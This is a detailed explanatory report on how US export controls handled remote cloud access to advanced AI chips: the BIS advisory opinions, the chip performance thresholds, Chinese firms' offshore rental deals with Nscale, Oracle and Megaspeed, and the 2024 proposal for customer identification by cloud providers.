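# Restricting Foreign Adversaries' Remote Access to US Cloud Computing and AI Models

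## Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of its most powerful AI chips to China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, to limit their access to the computing power needed to train and run advanced AI models. But a company can use chips without owning them, because cloud providers rent out computing power by the hour. A customer in Shanghai can send work to a data centre in Virginia or Malaysia almost as easily as a customer next door. Remote access means using a chip, program or model over a network without taking possession of it. Until November 2026, US export law mostly did not restrict remote access.

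Controls on exporting AI chips did not cover renting them remotely, because of the way export law defines an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, had confirmed this gap in writing thirteen years before it placed its first controls on AI chips. It narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) described the aim as aligning the protections on remote access with the existing controls on physical shipment. (BIS now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier government documents had "artificial intelligence".) American AI models raise a related problem, since foreign users can put questions to a model on an American company's servers without receiving a copy of it.

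### What the export rules cover

BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which the President signed in August 2018, and exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR apply to items, which can be physical goods, software or "technology", which here means technical information such as blueprints, manuals and instructions. Services are not items, which causes most of the difficulty in applying the EAR to cloud computing.

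Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List that gives each controlled product a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall mainly under 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them under 4A090. BIS also sorts destinations into country groups. Country Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran. China here includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau is outside the group, so the chip rules name it separately. For end users, BIS publishes an Entity List of companies and institutions to which exporters may not ship without a licence. Under end-use controls, an exporter who knows that an otherwise unrestricted part will go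 into a Chinese supercomputer, for example, needs a licence. "Knowledge" here includes an awareness that something is highly probable.

These requirements apply only when an item moves or changes hands, which the EAR divide into three categories. An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A *reexport* is a shipment or transmission of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* is a change in the end user or end use of an item within a single foreign country. BIS reads "in-country transfer" strictly. In the preamble to its October 2023 chip rule, BIS (2023) told one commenter that sending a machine to a repair shop, or even to another party for storage, is a transfer, because someone else now has the item and is using it for something. Having a technician do the same repair at the owner's site is not a transfer, provided the owner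 keeps possession and control of the machine.

The rules also cover some goods that have never been in the United States. This matters for AI chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. A foreign-made product falls under the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content, or if it is the "direct product" of certain American technology, software or tools. BIS explained that if neither is true, none of the other licence requirements apply to the product.

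In *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* (2011), the engineer and policy scholar John Villasenor wrote that legal jurisdiction is closely tied to location, and privacy and security to access, but export control "primarily addresses movement". If controlled data turn up on a server in Europe, the legal question is often whether they travelled there from the United States. Who can reach them over a network is a separate question. Such rules work well for shipped goods and downloads, but apply much less readily to a machine that stays in place while people use it remotely.

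### How BIS measures a chip

The October 2022 controls covered exports of advanced chips to China and Macau. BIS set the line using a chip's processing speed and the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips. Exporters complained that the speed calculation was ambiguous, partly because nobody had defined an "operation", and BIS agreed. The October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November 2023, replaced the old calculation with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

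**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and training a neural network consists mostly of repeating this operation. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the figure on a manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on.

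Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can perform 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, which Nvidia advertises as 312 trillion operations. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from looking weaker or stronger just because its speed is quoted at a different precision. Licence applicants add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment, so a thousand A100s come to 4,992,000.

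The stricter tier of the control, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a threshold the A100 just exceeds. It also covers chips with a TPP of only 1,600 or more if their performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with somewhat lower TPP or performance density. Neither tier covers chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, which exempts many ordinary gaming chips. BIS said it added the extra tests because some chips below the 2022 threshold were still useful for training AI with military applications.

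BIS also expanded the list of countries for which exporters needed a licence. Applications for China, the rest of Group D:5 and Macau faced a presumption of denial. Applications for the other countries faced a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

That exception is part of what is usually called the headquarters test. Under the 2022 controls, a Chinese company could have had chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad, and the test closed that route. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company operates. BIS later moved this requirement into a set of worldwide chip rules, which it then stopped enforcing. Some exporters were still unsure in 2026 whether the test applied, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of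 License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

Chinese companies have a somewhat better chance of buying advanced chips than they did in 2023. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), officials consider some licence applications for China case by case. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and only when they ship from the United States. The exporter still needs a licence and must supply extensive certifications to get one.

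### Three kinds of remote access

People discussing "the cloud loophole" often run together arrangements that differ in where the hardware is and in what the customer takes away.

In the simplest arrangement, a foreign company rents chips in an American data centre through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies computing power, storage and networking and the customer runs its own software. The chips stay in the United States, while the customer sends in its programs and data and gets back the results. If the customer trains an AI model, the results include the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model, so the customer can keep using it after the rental ends.

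The same company can instead rent American chips in a third country. The chips are exported in this case, but before the rental and to somebody else. If a data-centre operator in Malaysia imports them, for example, the exporter checks whether a shipment to that operator in Malaysia needs a licence. When the Chinese customer later logs in, it sends its data to Malaysia and receives the model weights from there. Neither the customer nor its data need enter the United States. The customer gets the same result as it would from an American data centre, but the US government has much less control over the operator.

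Using a model through an API is different from renting a chip. An API is an interface through which the customer sends prompts to a model on the provider's servers and gets back answers, such as text or computer code. Only the prompts and answers cross the border, while the chips, software and weights stay with the provider. If the provider closes the account, the customer keeps the answers but has no model to run, although with enough answers it may be able to train its own, a technique known as distillation. The provider can also monitor use more easily because it processes every prompt, whereas a company that rents out bare computing power may not know what its customers are running.

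### The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014

BIS first took a position on these services in an advisory opinion of 13 January 2009. An advisory opinion is a letter telling one company how the regulations apply to the facts the company has described. It does not have the standing of a regulation. The company had asked about "grid" and "cloud" computing, which were new enough that BIS began the letter by explaining them.

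BIS (2009) said that providing computational capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The regulations govern items, and a rental does not deliver one. If the provider also sent the user an item, such as a controlled program or an unpublished technical manual, it would be exporting that item.

The company had also asked who is responsible when data leave the provider's machines. Under the EAR, an exporter must be in the United States and have the power to decide whether an item leaves the country. That power belongs to a "principal party in interest", a party that gets the main benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that a customer who exports its stored data, or the results of its computations, gets the main benefit of that export. The provider is therefore not the exporter, unless it has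 agreed to act as the customer's agent. Lawyers often shorten this to "the customer exports, the provider does not", which is right for an American customer but not for a foreign one. BIS noted that a foreign customer cannot be "the exporter" either, because it is not in the United States, so nobody fills the role that carries most of the duties under the regulations. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) described the opinion's logic as "a bit at odds" with the normal approach.

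The main answer meant that a provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS did keep one restriction, under which an American who knows that a service will directly assist in making missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, needs a licence for that service even if no item changes hands. This restriction depends on knowledge, and the company said that a cloud provider could not see which applications its customers ran. BIS also warned that Treasury Department sanctions might separately require a licence to serve some countries and persons.

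BIS already had a way to control remote use, as a less noticed part of the letter shows. One of the licence exceptions for computers, called APP, applied on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not access the exported machine "either physically or computationally". BIS confirmed that this condition would still apply to a computer held by a cloud provider, even though the cloud service itself was outside the EAR. It then lifted the condition for services that spread work over many machines in such a way that nobody could tell which customer was using which one. That concession made sense for the loose networks of assorted computers that the company had described in 2008. It suits a modern AI cluster badly, because a single customer may lease thousands of identical chips for months and the operator knows which ones they are.

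After a second opinion in 2011, on cloud computing and "deemed" exports (the release of technology or source code to foreign nationals inside the United States), BIS addressed cloud software on 13 November 2014. A company wanted to run an online store whose customers would use programs on its servers without downloading them, and some of the programs contained controlled encryption. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the 2009 reasoning: the foreign user sends in data and gets processed data back, and "there is no export of software". No licence was therefore required, even if the user was a foreign government agency that would have needed one to receive the program itself. BIS also said that government users who ran a program on a server abroad were not causing a reexport, provided the program had reached that server lawfully. DeButts (2014), a lawyer's note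 from December, concluded that providers now had complete guidance on how to serve foreign customers without triggering export licensing.

The 2014 letter is the closest thing in these opinions to a ruling on model APIs. It concerned an encryption program, but the facts are nearly the same for a language model, since in both cases a program on the server processes an input and sends back an output. BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", which leaves room to argue that some model output, such as detailed instructions for making a controlled product, is itself a controlled export. For most of the period in question, nobody had much reason to settle that point.

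The argument for third-country rentals is weaker because neither the 2009 letter nor the 2014 one deals with in-country transfers. When an operator in Malaysia starts renting its chips to a Chinese company, the chips don't move, so there is no reexport. But a transfer needs only a change of end user or end use. The repair-shop example suggests that BIS gives weight to possession and control, which the operator keeps, and the industry read the opinions as covering rentals abroad. Wiley (2026) likewise writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that, before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to places where exporting the hardware would have required a licence. However, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that ended that position for large data centres, treats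 an operator that begins supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power as making a transfer. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

### What a Chinese company could and could not do

Suppose that in early 2024 a company with its headquarters in Shanghai wants the use of a thousand A100s.

If a company headquartered in Shanghai ordered a thousand of the restricted chips for delivery there, the exporter would need a licence, and BIS would presume denial. If the company ordered them through its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, the exporter would still need a licence because of the headquarters test. But a Malaysian-owned operator could import the same chips without a licence, since Malaysia was not then on the list of restricted destinations, and rent all of them to the Shanghai company. An American provider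 could also rent that company the chips from a data centre in Virginia. Under the 2009 reasoning, the provider would not have to ask where the customer came from, as long as it did not know that the work would help to build the weapons covered by the remaining restriction.

Being on the Entity List made little difference to whether a company could rent chips. As BIS described them in 2023, the list's licence requirements apply to exports, reexports and transfers that are subject to the EAR. If renting out computing power is none of these, a listed company could rent as freely as any other, unless Treasury sanctions also applied to it. Several Chinese companies did rent American chips.

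BIS justified the controls by what advanced chips make possible, namely AI models and supercomputers that help with weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. If that was their purpose, it hardly matters who owns the chips, because a model trained on rented ones is just as useful to an army. But renting does leave the customer's access less secure. A cloud provider can end the rental, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to, but neither can cut off access to chips the customer owns and keeps in China.

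BIS was aware of the problem by October 2023. A commenter on the 2022 controls had pointed out that Chinese companies could move their supercomputing work to machines in other countries, "possibly including those in the United States", and had asked what BIS intended, given its old opinions. BIS replied that it was "also concerned" and was still considering a regulatory response. The October 2023 rule placed no restrictions on IaaS providers, according to the law firm Covington's client alert *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023).

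BIS instead asked for comments, due by 18 December 2023, on what further rules might be needed for customers who rent computing power to develop large "dual-use" AI models, those with both civilian and military uses. It suggested that a threshold might be based on a model's size, the computing power used to train it or the amount of training data. It also asked providers how they would be able to tell that a customer was developing such a model. This question mattered because the 2009 opinion had begun with a company telling BIS that it could not see what its customers ran.

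## How Chinese companies have used American chips they cannot buy

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, three of China's largest technology companies, have each arranged to use advanced American AI chips in data centres outside China. The largest of the deals described here covers about 100,000 chips, a hundred times as many as in the example above. Much of the detail comes from Financial Times, Reuters and Bloomberg reports published between September and December 2026, which drew on company records and interviews with people who knew about the deals.

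Such rentals were generally lawful until November 2026, provided the chips had reached the data centre legally and stayed there.

| Customer | Operator and location | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Nscale (British), in Norway | 2,304 Nvidia B200s | Stock-market filing and press reports |
| Tencent | Oracle (American), in Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type undisclosed | Unnamed people |
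| Tencent | Nscale, in Indonesia | About 6,000 Nvidia GB300s, planned | Unnamed people |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed (Singaporean), in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand | Thousands of servers on paper, deliveries unconfirmed | Internal documents, corporate and customs records, unnamed people |

### ByteDance in Norway, Tencent in Southeast Asia

Part of the evidence for ByteDance's deal comes from a stock-market filing. Nscale, which rents out computing power for AI, applied in September 2026 to list its shares in the United States, and a supporting document named Spring (SG) Pte Ltd as a significant customer. The filing did not name ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore and put its share of Nscale's 2025 revenue at 73%. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer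 before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance was renting 2,304 B200s in Norway. The chips are in Nscale's data centre at Glomfjord (Seglsten, 2026, *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge*).

The headquarters test would have applied to a shipment of B200 chips to Spring, whose ultimate parent is Chinese, but not to a shipment to Nscale, which is British.

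Tencent's deal with Oracle is about forty times larger, but the public evidence for it is thinner. According to Dina's *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Tencent would rent 100,000 advanced chips in Oracle data centres outside China for $7 billion. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the deal. They described a five-year lease, agreed in 2026, of chips at many sites in Southeast Asia, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews' *Tencent арендовала 100 тыс. чипов у Oracle чтобы ускорить развитие своих ИИ-систем* (2026), which calls it Tencent's largest rental of computing power outside China.

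Downing (2026) pointed out in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* that neither company has disclosed which chips the lease covers. The amount of computing power involved is therefore uncertain, because some advanced chips are several times as powerful as others. Spread over five years of continuous use, $7 billion comes to about $1.60 per chip per hour, which Downing estimated at 43% below the standard rate for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Tencent may have won a large discount for a long commitment, or it may be renting older chips.

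Oracle is the only American company renting out chips in the four cases, so US authorities have more direct power over it than over Nscale or Megaspeed, even though its machines are in Southeast Asia.

Tencent's other reported deal is with Nscale, for about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. The GB300, like the B200, belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The deal is one of several, worth about $3 billion in total, that Nscale has made with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The agreements are at different stages, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements*, and Tencent's is still a plan. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times report, labels the story a rumour because it depends on unnamed sources.

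### Alibaba and Megaspeed

Journalists have found far more paperwork on Alibaba's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming business 7Road. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Free Malaysia Today.

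Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's findings from corporate and customs records. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. On 18 June it paid Megaspeed up to $474 million in advance, and within a week Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement was for renting AI computing power and that the payment was a deposit. Such deposits are normal for "neoclouds", young companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, because they often wait for a guaranteed customer before buying them.

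On the day of the payment, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, also pledged computing and network equipment to Apex as security for its obligations, according to corporate records cited in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). The pledge was still active in November 2026. If Apex had enforced it and taken restricted chips, a company with a Chinese parent would have owned them, and the transfer would probably have required a licence.

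Reuters later reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion on paper. Its list of the largest, in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), includes both what Megaspeed agreed to supply to Alibaba and what it ordered from hardware makers. Two pairs of entries match so closely that Megaspeed was probably buying particular machines to fill particular Alibaba contracts:

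- One Alibaba agreement, worth $445 million, covers 2,248 "computing modules". Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chip for $547 million. Such servers normally hold eight chips each, which would make about 18,000 chips.
- Another agreement, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). In July 2025 the same subsidiary ordered 249 GB300 modules for $804 million. At $3.2 million each, these are almost certainly full racks of 72 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at about 2.5 petaflops for 16-bit arithmetic, and 249 × 72 × 2.5 is exactly 44,820.

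The deposits were unusually large. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, both about $3.45 million per machine. Megaspeed's GB300 racks cost $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with additional components. If the machines were similar, Alibaba deposited roughly the full price of the hardware before using it. Both entries amend the same agreement, though, so one may have replaced the other.

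Formally, Alibaba would still be renting, because Megaspeed would own and run the machines. Economically, the arrangement looks closer to Alibaba paying for chips that another company held on its behalf. Cheong and Liang report that the investment firm Culper Research made a similar allegation in May 2026, suggesting that Megaspeed may have paid for its chips with billions of dollars that Alibaba supplied by way of Apex. Culper had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price and stood to profit if investors believed the claim, but the deposits that Reuters found are consistent with it. Financing a cloud provider's chip purchases does not in itself breach export law.

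Reuters could not establish which transactions went ahead, who used the computing power or whether anyone obtained the US licences some purchases might have required. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), the main Reuters story, adds that the documents do not show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely. The documents are therefore strong evidence of what Alibaba and Megaspeed planned, but weaker evidence of what Alibaba received.

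### Where renting and smuggling overlap

Megaspeed could lawfully supply Alibaba from Malaysia only if it had acquired its chips lawfully, and US investigators have doubts about whether it did. They have been examining who really owns the company, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). If its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, the headquarters test covered Megaspeed's purchases too, even if the chips never left Malaysia.

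The investigators are also asking whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. The Financial Times reported that a network of companies linked to Alice Huang had moved chips along smuggling routes through Southeast Asia for sale on the Chinese black market. *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) acknowledges that it is still unclear how many chips reached China or how they got there. The records Reuters reviewed contain no evidence that hardware reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has said that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

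There is better evidence that some restricted hardware reached China. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, responded that a GB300 rack at the site was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai. It holds only 72 chips, while the Alibaba contracts cover thousands of machines, so it does not show that those contracts were a cover for smuggling.

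US prosecutors treat physically moving chips as a crime in itself. In a case unrelated to Megaspeed, the Department of Justice brought charges over alleged exports of Nvidia chips to China between September 2023 and November 2025, and those charges did not depend on who was using a data centre abroad. Megaspeed's case is harder to classify because the same company may have rented out chips lawfully, bought them unlawfully and diverted some to China.

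The case became a political crisis because of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials suspected of spying for China. Beijing has called that accusation a smear. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, after President Trump intervened in his favour. Between those dates, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). On the day Huang returned, the department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List.

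The government's inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site inspection and interviewed Alice Huang, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Such an inspection can confirm that chips are where they should be, but it cannot establish who is using them over a network.

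Nvidia's own ban had limits too. The month after it, Megaspeed ordered 249 GB300 racks from another seller, Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Whether Aivres delivered the racks is unknown. Nvidia has since told Reuters that it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

BIS said it listed the seven companies in November because of a "significant risk" that they were or might become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the decision. The listing does not ban remote rental in general, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List*. The listing can stop Megaspeed from expanding, but it would not by itself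 prevent Alibaba from renting chips from another operator.

### How much computing power, and what for

The total number of chips in these deals is uncertain. ByteDance's chips in Norway and Tencent's two deals come to about 108,000 chips, but more than 90% are in the Oracle lease, and nobody has identified those chips. Alibaba's contracts would add tens of thousands if Megaspeed delivered all the machines.

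Adding up the dollar amounts is no more reliable. A person familiar with the deals told Reuters that Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing power in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg estimated from Malaysian and Indonesian trade records that Megaspeed had acquired about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment. Radar Digital warns against adding the two figures because one is for services and the other is for hardware. If Apex's deposits paid for some of that hardware, the sum would also count that money twice. The $13.3 billion in Megaspeed's records has a similar problem because it includes loans, amendments and overlapping transactions.

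Power capacity allows a rough comparison with China's domestic data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data-centre facilities building by building and put their combined capacity at over 24 gigawatts, though it noted that published estimates differed by a factor of fifteen. A modern AI chip needs roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 108,000 chips would draw about 160 to 220 megawatts. Megaspeed's two largest Malaysian data-centre projects, one of which is only proposed, would provide another 196 megawatts. Together, the chips and the projects amount to less than 2% of the Chinese total.

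This percentage probably understates how much the rented chips matter. The 24 gigawatts power every kind of data centre, including those that host websites and store files, and a megawatt of Blackwell chips does far more AI work than a megawatt of ordinary servers. The calculation also leaves out deals that are not public, but it counts some capacity that may never have come into service.

Renting also gave Chinese companies access to chips that were scarce at home. In February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, two months after President Trump decided to allow the sales (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By then, Megaspeed had recorded its order for about 18,000 H200s in Malaysia.

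Much less is clear about what the customers did with the chips. Reuters describes Megaspeed's market as Chinese companies seeking computing power to develop frontier AI models. But a company can also use rented chips to run a finished model for its own users, or to recommend videos and products. ByteDance has TikTok users around the world and Alibaba owns Lazada, an online shopping business in Southeast Asia, so both have ordinary reasons to want computing power outside China. The difference between training a model and these other uses matters for export policy because only training gives the customer new model weights that it can take back to China.

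Alibaba may not be the final user. It is a large cloud provider, and Apex's immediate parent is part of its cloud business, so Alibaba could rent the same chips to other companies. Megaspeed might then know only that its customer was Apex.

The contracts cannot show which Chinese models, if any, were trained on rented American chips. They list customers, prices and machines, but evidence of a training run would be in the operator's or customer's logs. Examining a finished model would not help much either, because its weights carry no reliable record of where it was trained.

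## The 2024 proposal that cloud providers identify foreign customers and report training runs

Cloud providers hold much of the evidence about who trains AI models on rented chips, but at the start of 2024 American providers had no general duty to give it to the government. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to tell the department whenever they knew that a foreign customer was going to train a large AI model.

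The proposal would mainly have helped the government learn which foreign companies were training large models on American clouds and roughly how much computing power each was using. It would not have barred Chinese companies from renting American chips. A company that identified itself truthfully could have kept its account unless the department had acted against it or its country over hacking.

### Two executive orders

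The identity checks began as a measure against foreign hackers, who were renting American servers to steal data and spy, then moving to new ones before investigators could obtain the records. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not keep track of their customers. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The department asked for comments that September and received 21. It had not proposed a rule when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI, on 30 October 2023. Biden's order added the reports on training runs and extended the identity checks to people who rent through foreign resellers.

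The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Although BIS wrote the rule, it was not an export control. Both orders rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. IEEPA covers transactions, including services, so BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing did not prevent the rule.

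### Which providers and services it would have reached

The duties would have fallen on any "US person" that offers IaaS, including resellers. The term covers American companies, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. BIS left out American companies' foreign subsidiaries, after commenters argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond Order 13984. A subsidiary, unlike a branch, is legally separate from its parent company, so a provider's duties could have depended on whether it operated abroad through branches or subsidiaries.

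That limit would have excluded at least some of the deals with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Nscale is British and Megaspeed is Singaporean, so neither would have had to tell the US government anything about its Chinese customers. Oracle is American, but the proposal would have covered its lease to Tencent only if Oracle itself, rather than a subsidiary in Southeast Asia, was the provider.

BIS defined IaaS broadly enough to include free trials and whole machines leased to a single customer. But the definition covered only services on which customers can run software they choose, so it probably would have excluded model APIs.

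A provider would have had to identify every foreign customer in the same way, whether a German university or a Chinese technology company.

### Identifying the customer

Each provider would have had to write and follow a Customer Identification Program, a set of know-your-customer procedures similar to a bank's. Suppose that Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore, had applied to an American provider for an account. The provider would first have had to find out whether the applicant and all its owners were US persons, in which case it could have stopped there. Since Spring is foreign, the provider would have gone on to record:

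- its name, main business address and country of incorporation, and the places from which it would use the service;
- its email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment;
- the names of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it.

The provider would also have logged the internet addresses from which Spring used or administered the account, with the date and time of each connection. Most of this list comes from Order 13984, the White House's *Executive Order Taking Additional Steps*. BIS left out national identity numbers, which it considered too burdensome to collect and unnecessary for establishing a person's identity.

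Before opening the account, the provider would have had to verify these details, using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. BIS would have let each provider design its checks according to the risks of its business. The provider's written procedures would have had to specify when, after a failed check, to refuse the account, allow limited use under closer monitoring or close the account. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

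The definition of a beneficial owner would have weakened these checks for a company like Spring. BIS defined one as an *individual* who either exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. ByteDance is a company, so the provider would not have had to list it as an owner. Five shareholders with 20% each would also have fallen below the ownership threshold, although any who exercised substantial control would still have counted. A careful provider would probably have discovered ByteDance while looking for the people behind Spring, but the form had no line for the country where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The headquarters test for chip shipments depends on that country. BIS returned to ownership in its November 2026 rule.

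Some commenters in 2021 predicted that identity checks would fail because malicious hackers are skilled at avoiding them. BIS responded that its approach let providers adjust their checks as hackers changed their methods. The objection is convincing for someone who needs a cheap server for a week and can pay with a stolen card, but less so for a customer that wants thousands of AI chips for months, since a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars involves negotiations, deposits and bank transfers. Such a customer is more likely to hide behind a real company than a false name, for instance by renting through a reseller.

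BIS's proposal also covered foreign resellers. An American provider could have sold to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own customer identification programme, and would have had to give BIS a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If the provider learned that a reseller had not fixed a failing programme, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The rule would have applied to a Chinese cloud company that rented chips from an American provider and sublet them, but the provider would have depended on that company to identify the final users honestly.

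Once a year, every provider would have certified to BIS that its programme was up to date. In its first certification, the provider would have described how it verified customers and how it detected hacking and large training runs. It would also have listed its foreign resellers and given the number of foreign accounts whose holders it could not verify, with a date for closing them. BIS could then have inspected the programme or asked for an audit.

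### An exemption that left a gap

A provider could have gained an exemption from the identification programme by setting up an approved scheme to deter abuse. Under the scheme, the provider would have had to watch for warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond to them. In deciding whether to grant the exemption, the Secretary of Commerce would have considered whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with law enforcement and shared information with other providers. Several commenters had opposed any exemptions, arguing that they defeated the purpose of Order 13984. Others wanted a way to avoid the cost of checking every customer, and the order expressly allowed exemptions.

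The exemption makes some sense for hacking, because a provider that catches suspicious behaviour quickly may do more good than one that collects identity documents. It fits the AI part of the proposal badly, because an exempt provider would still have had to name the foreign customer and its beneficial owners in each report of a training run, but would not have had to collect and verify those details when the customer opened its account. Training a model for a lawful business also produces few of the warning signs that providers would use to detect hacking.

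### Cutting off a customer or a country

The strongest powers in the proposal were two "special measures" from Order 13984. The Secretary could have used one to prohibit or restrict accounts held by people in a particular foreign country, and the other to do the same to accounts held by a particular foreign person or company.

To act against a country, the Secretary would have needed reasonable grounds to conclude that a significant number of foreign persons there were obtaining American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or were offering such services to others who used them that way. To act against a person or company, the Secretary would have needed evidence of a pattern of such conduct. Training a powerful model would not have been sufficient grounds for either, even if the company training it worked with the Chinese military. In principle, however, the Secretary could have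 used evidence of hacking from China to bar every customer there, including companies that had no part in the hacking.

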